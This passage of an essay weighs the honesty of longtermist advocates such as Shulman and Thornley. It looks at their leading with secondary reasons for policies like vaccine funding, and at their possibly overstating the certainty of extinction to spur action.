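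Leading with a secondary reason seems honest if the speaker believes it, if it is enough to justify the request, and if they answer truthfully when asked what else they want. Shulman and Thornley meet this standard. They say openly that they are advising longtermists, and their promise to stop at what citizens will pay addresses the fear that they will ask for more later, although outsiders can't enforce it. Shulman's work with Bostrom on digital minds helps explain why some people would want that promise in writing, though it doesn't weaken the case for vaccines.

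Exaggerating the danger is harder to defend. After many conversations, Olvera suspects that some people who speak as if extinction were certain privately think the chance is real but smaller, and sound certain to spur action. She names nobody and may be wrong. But an advocate who did this would be misleading people about the probability of extinction, the number they most need, and listeners who found out would have good reason to doubt later warnings.
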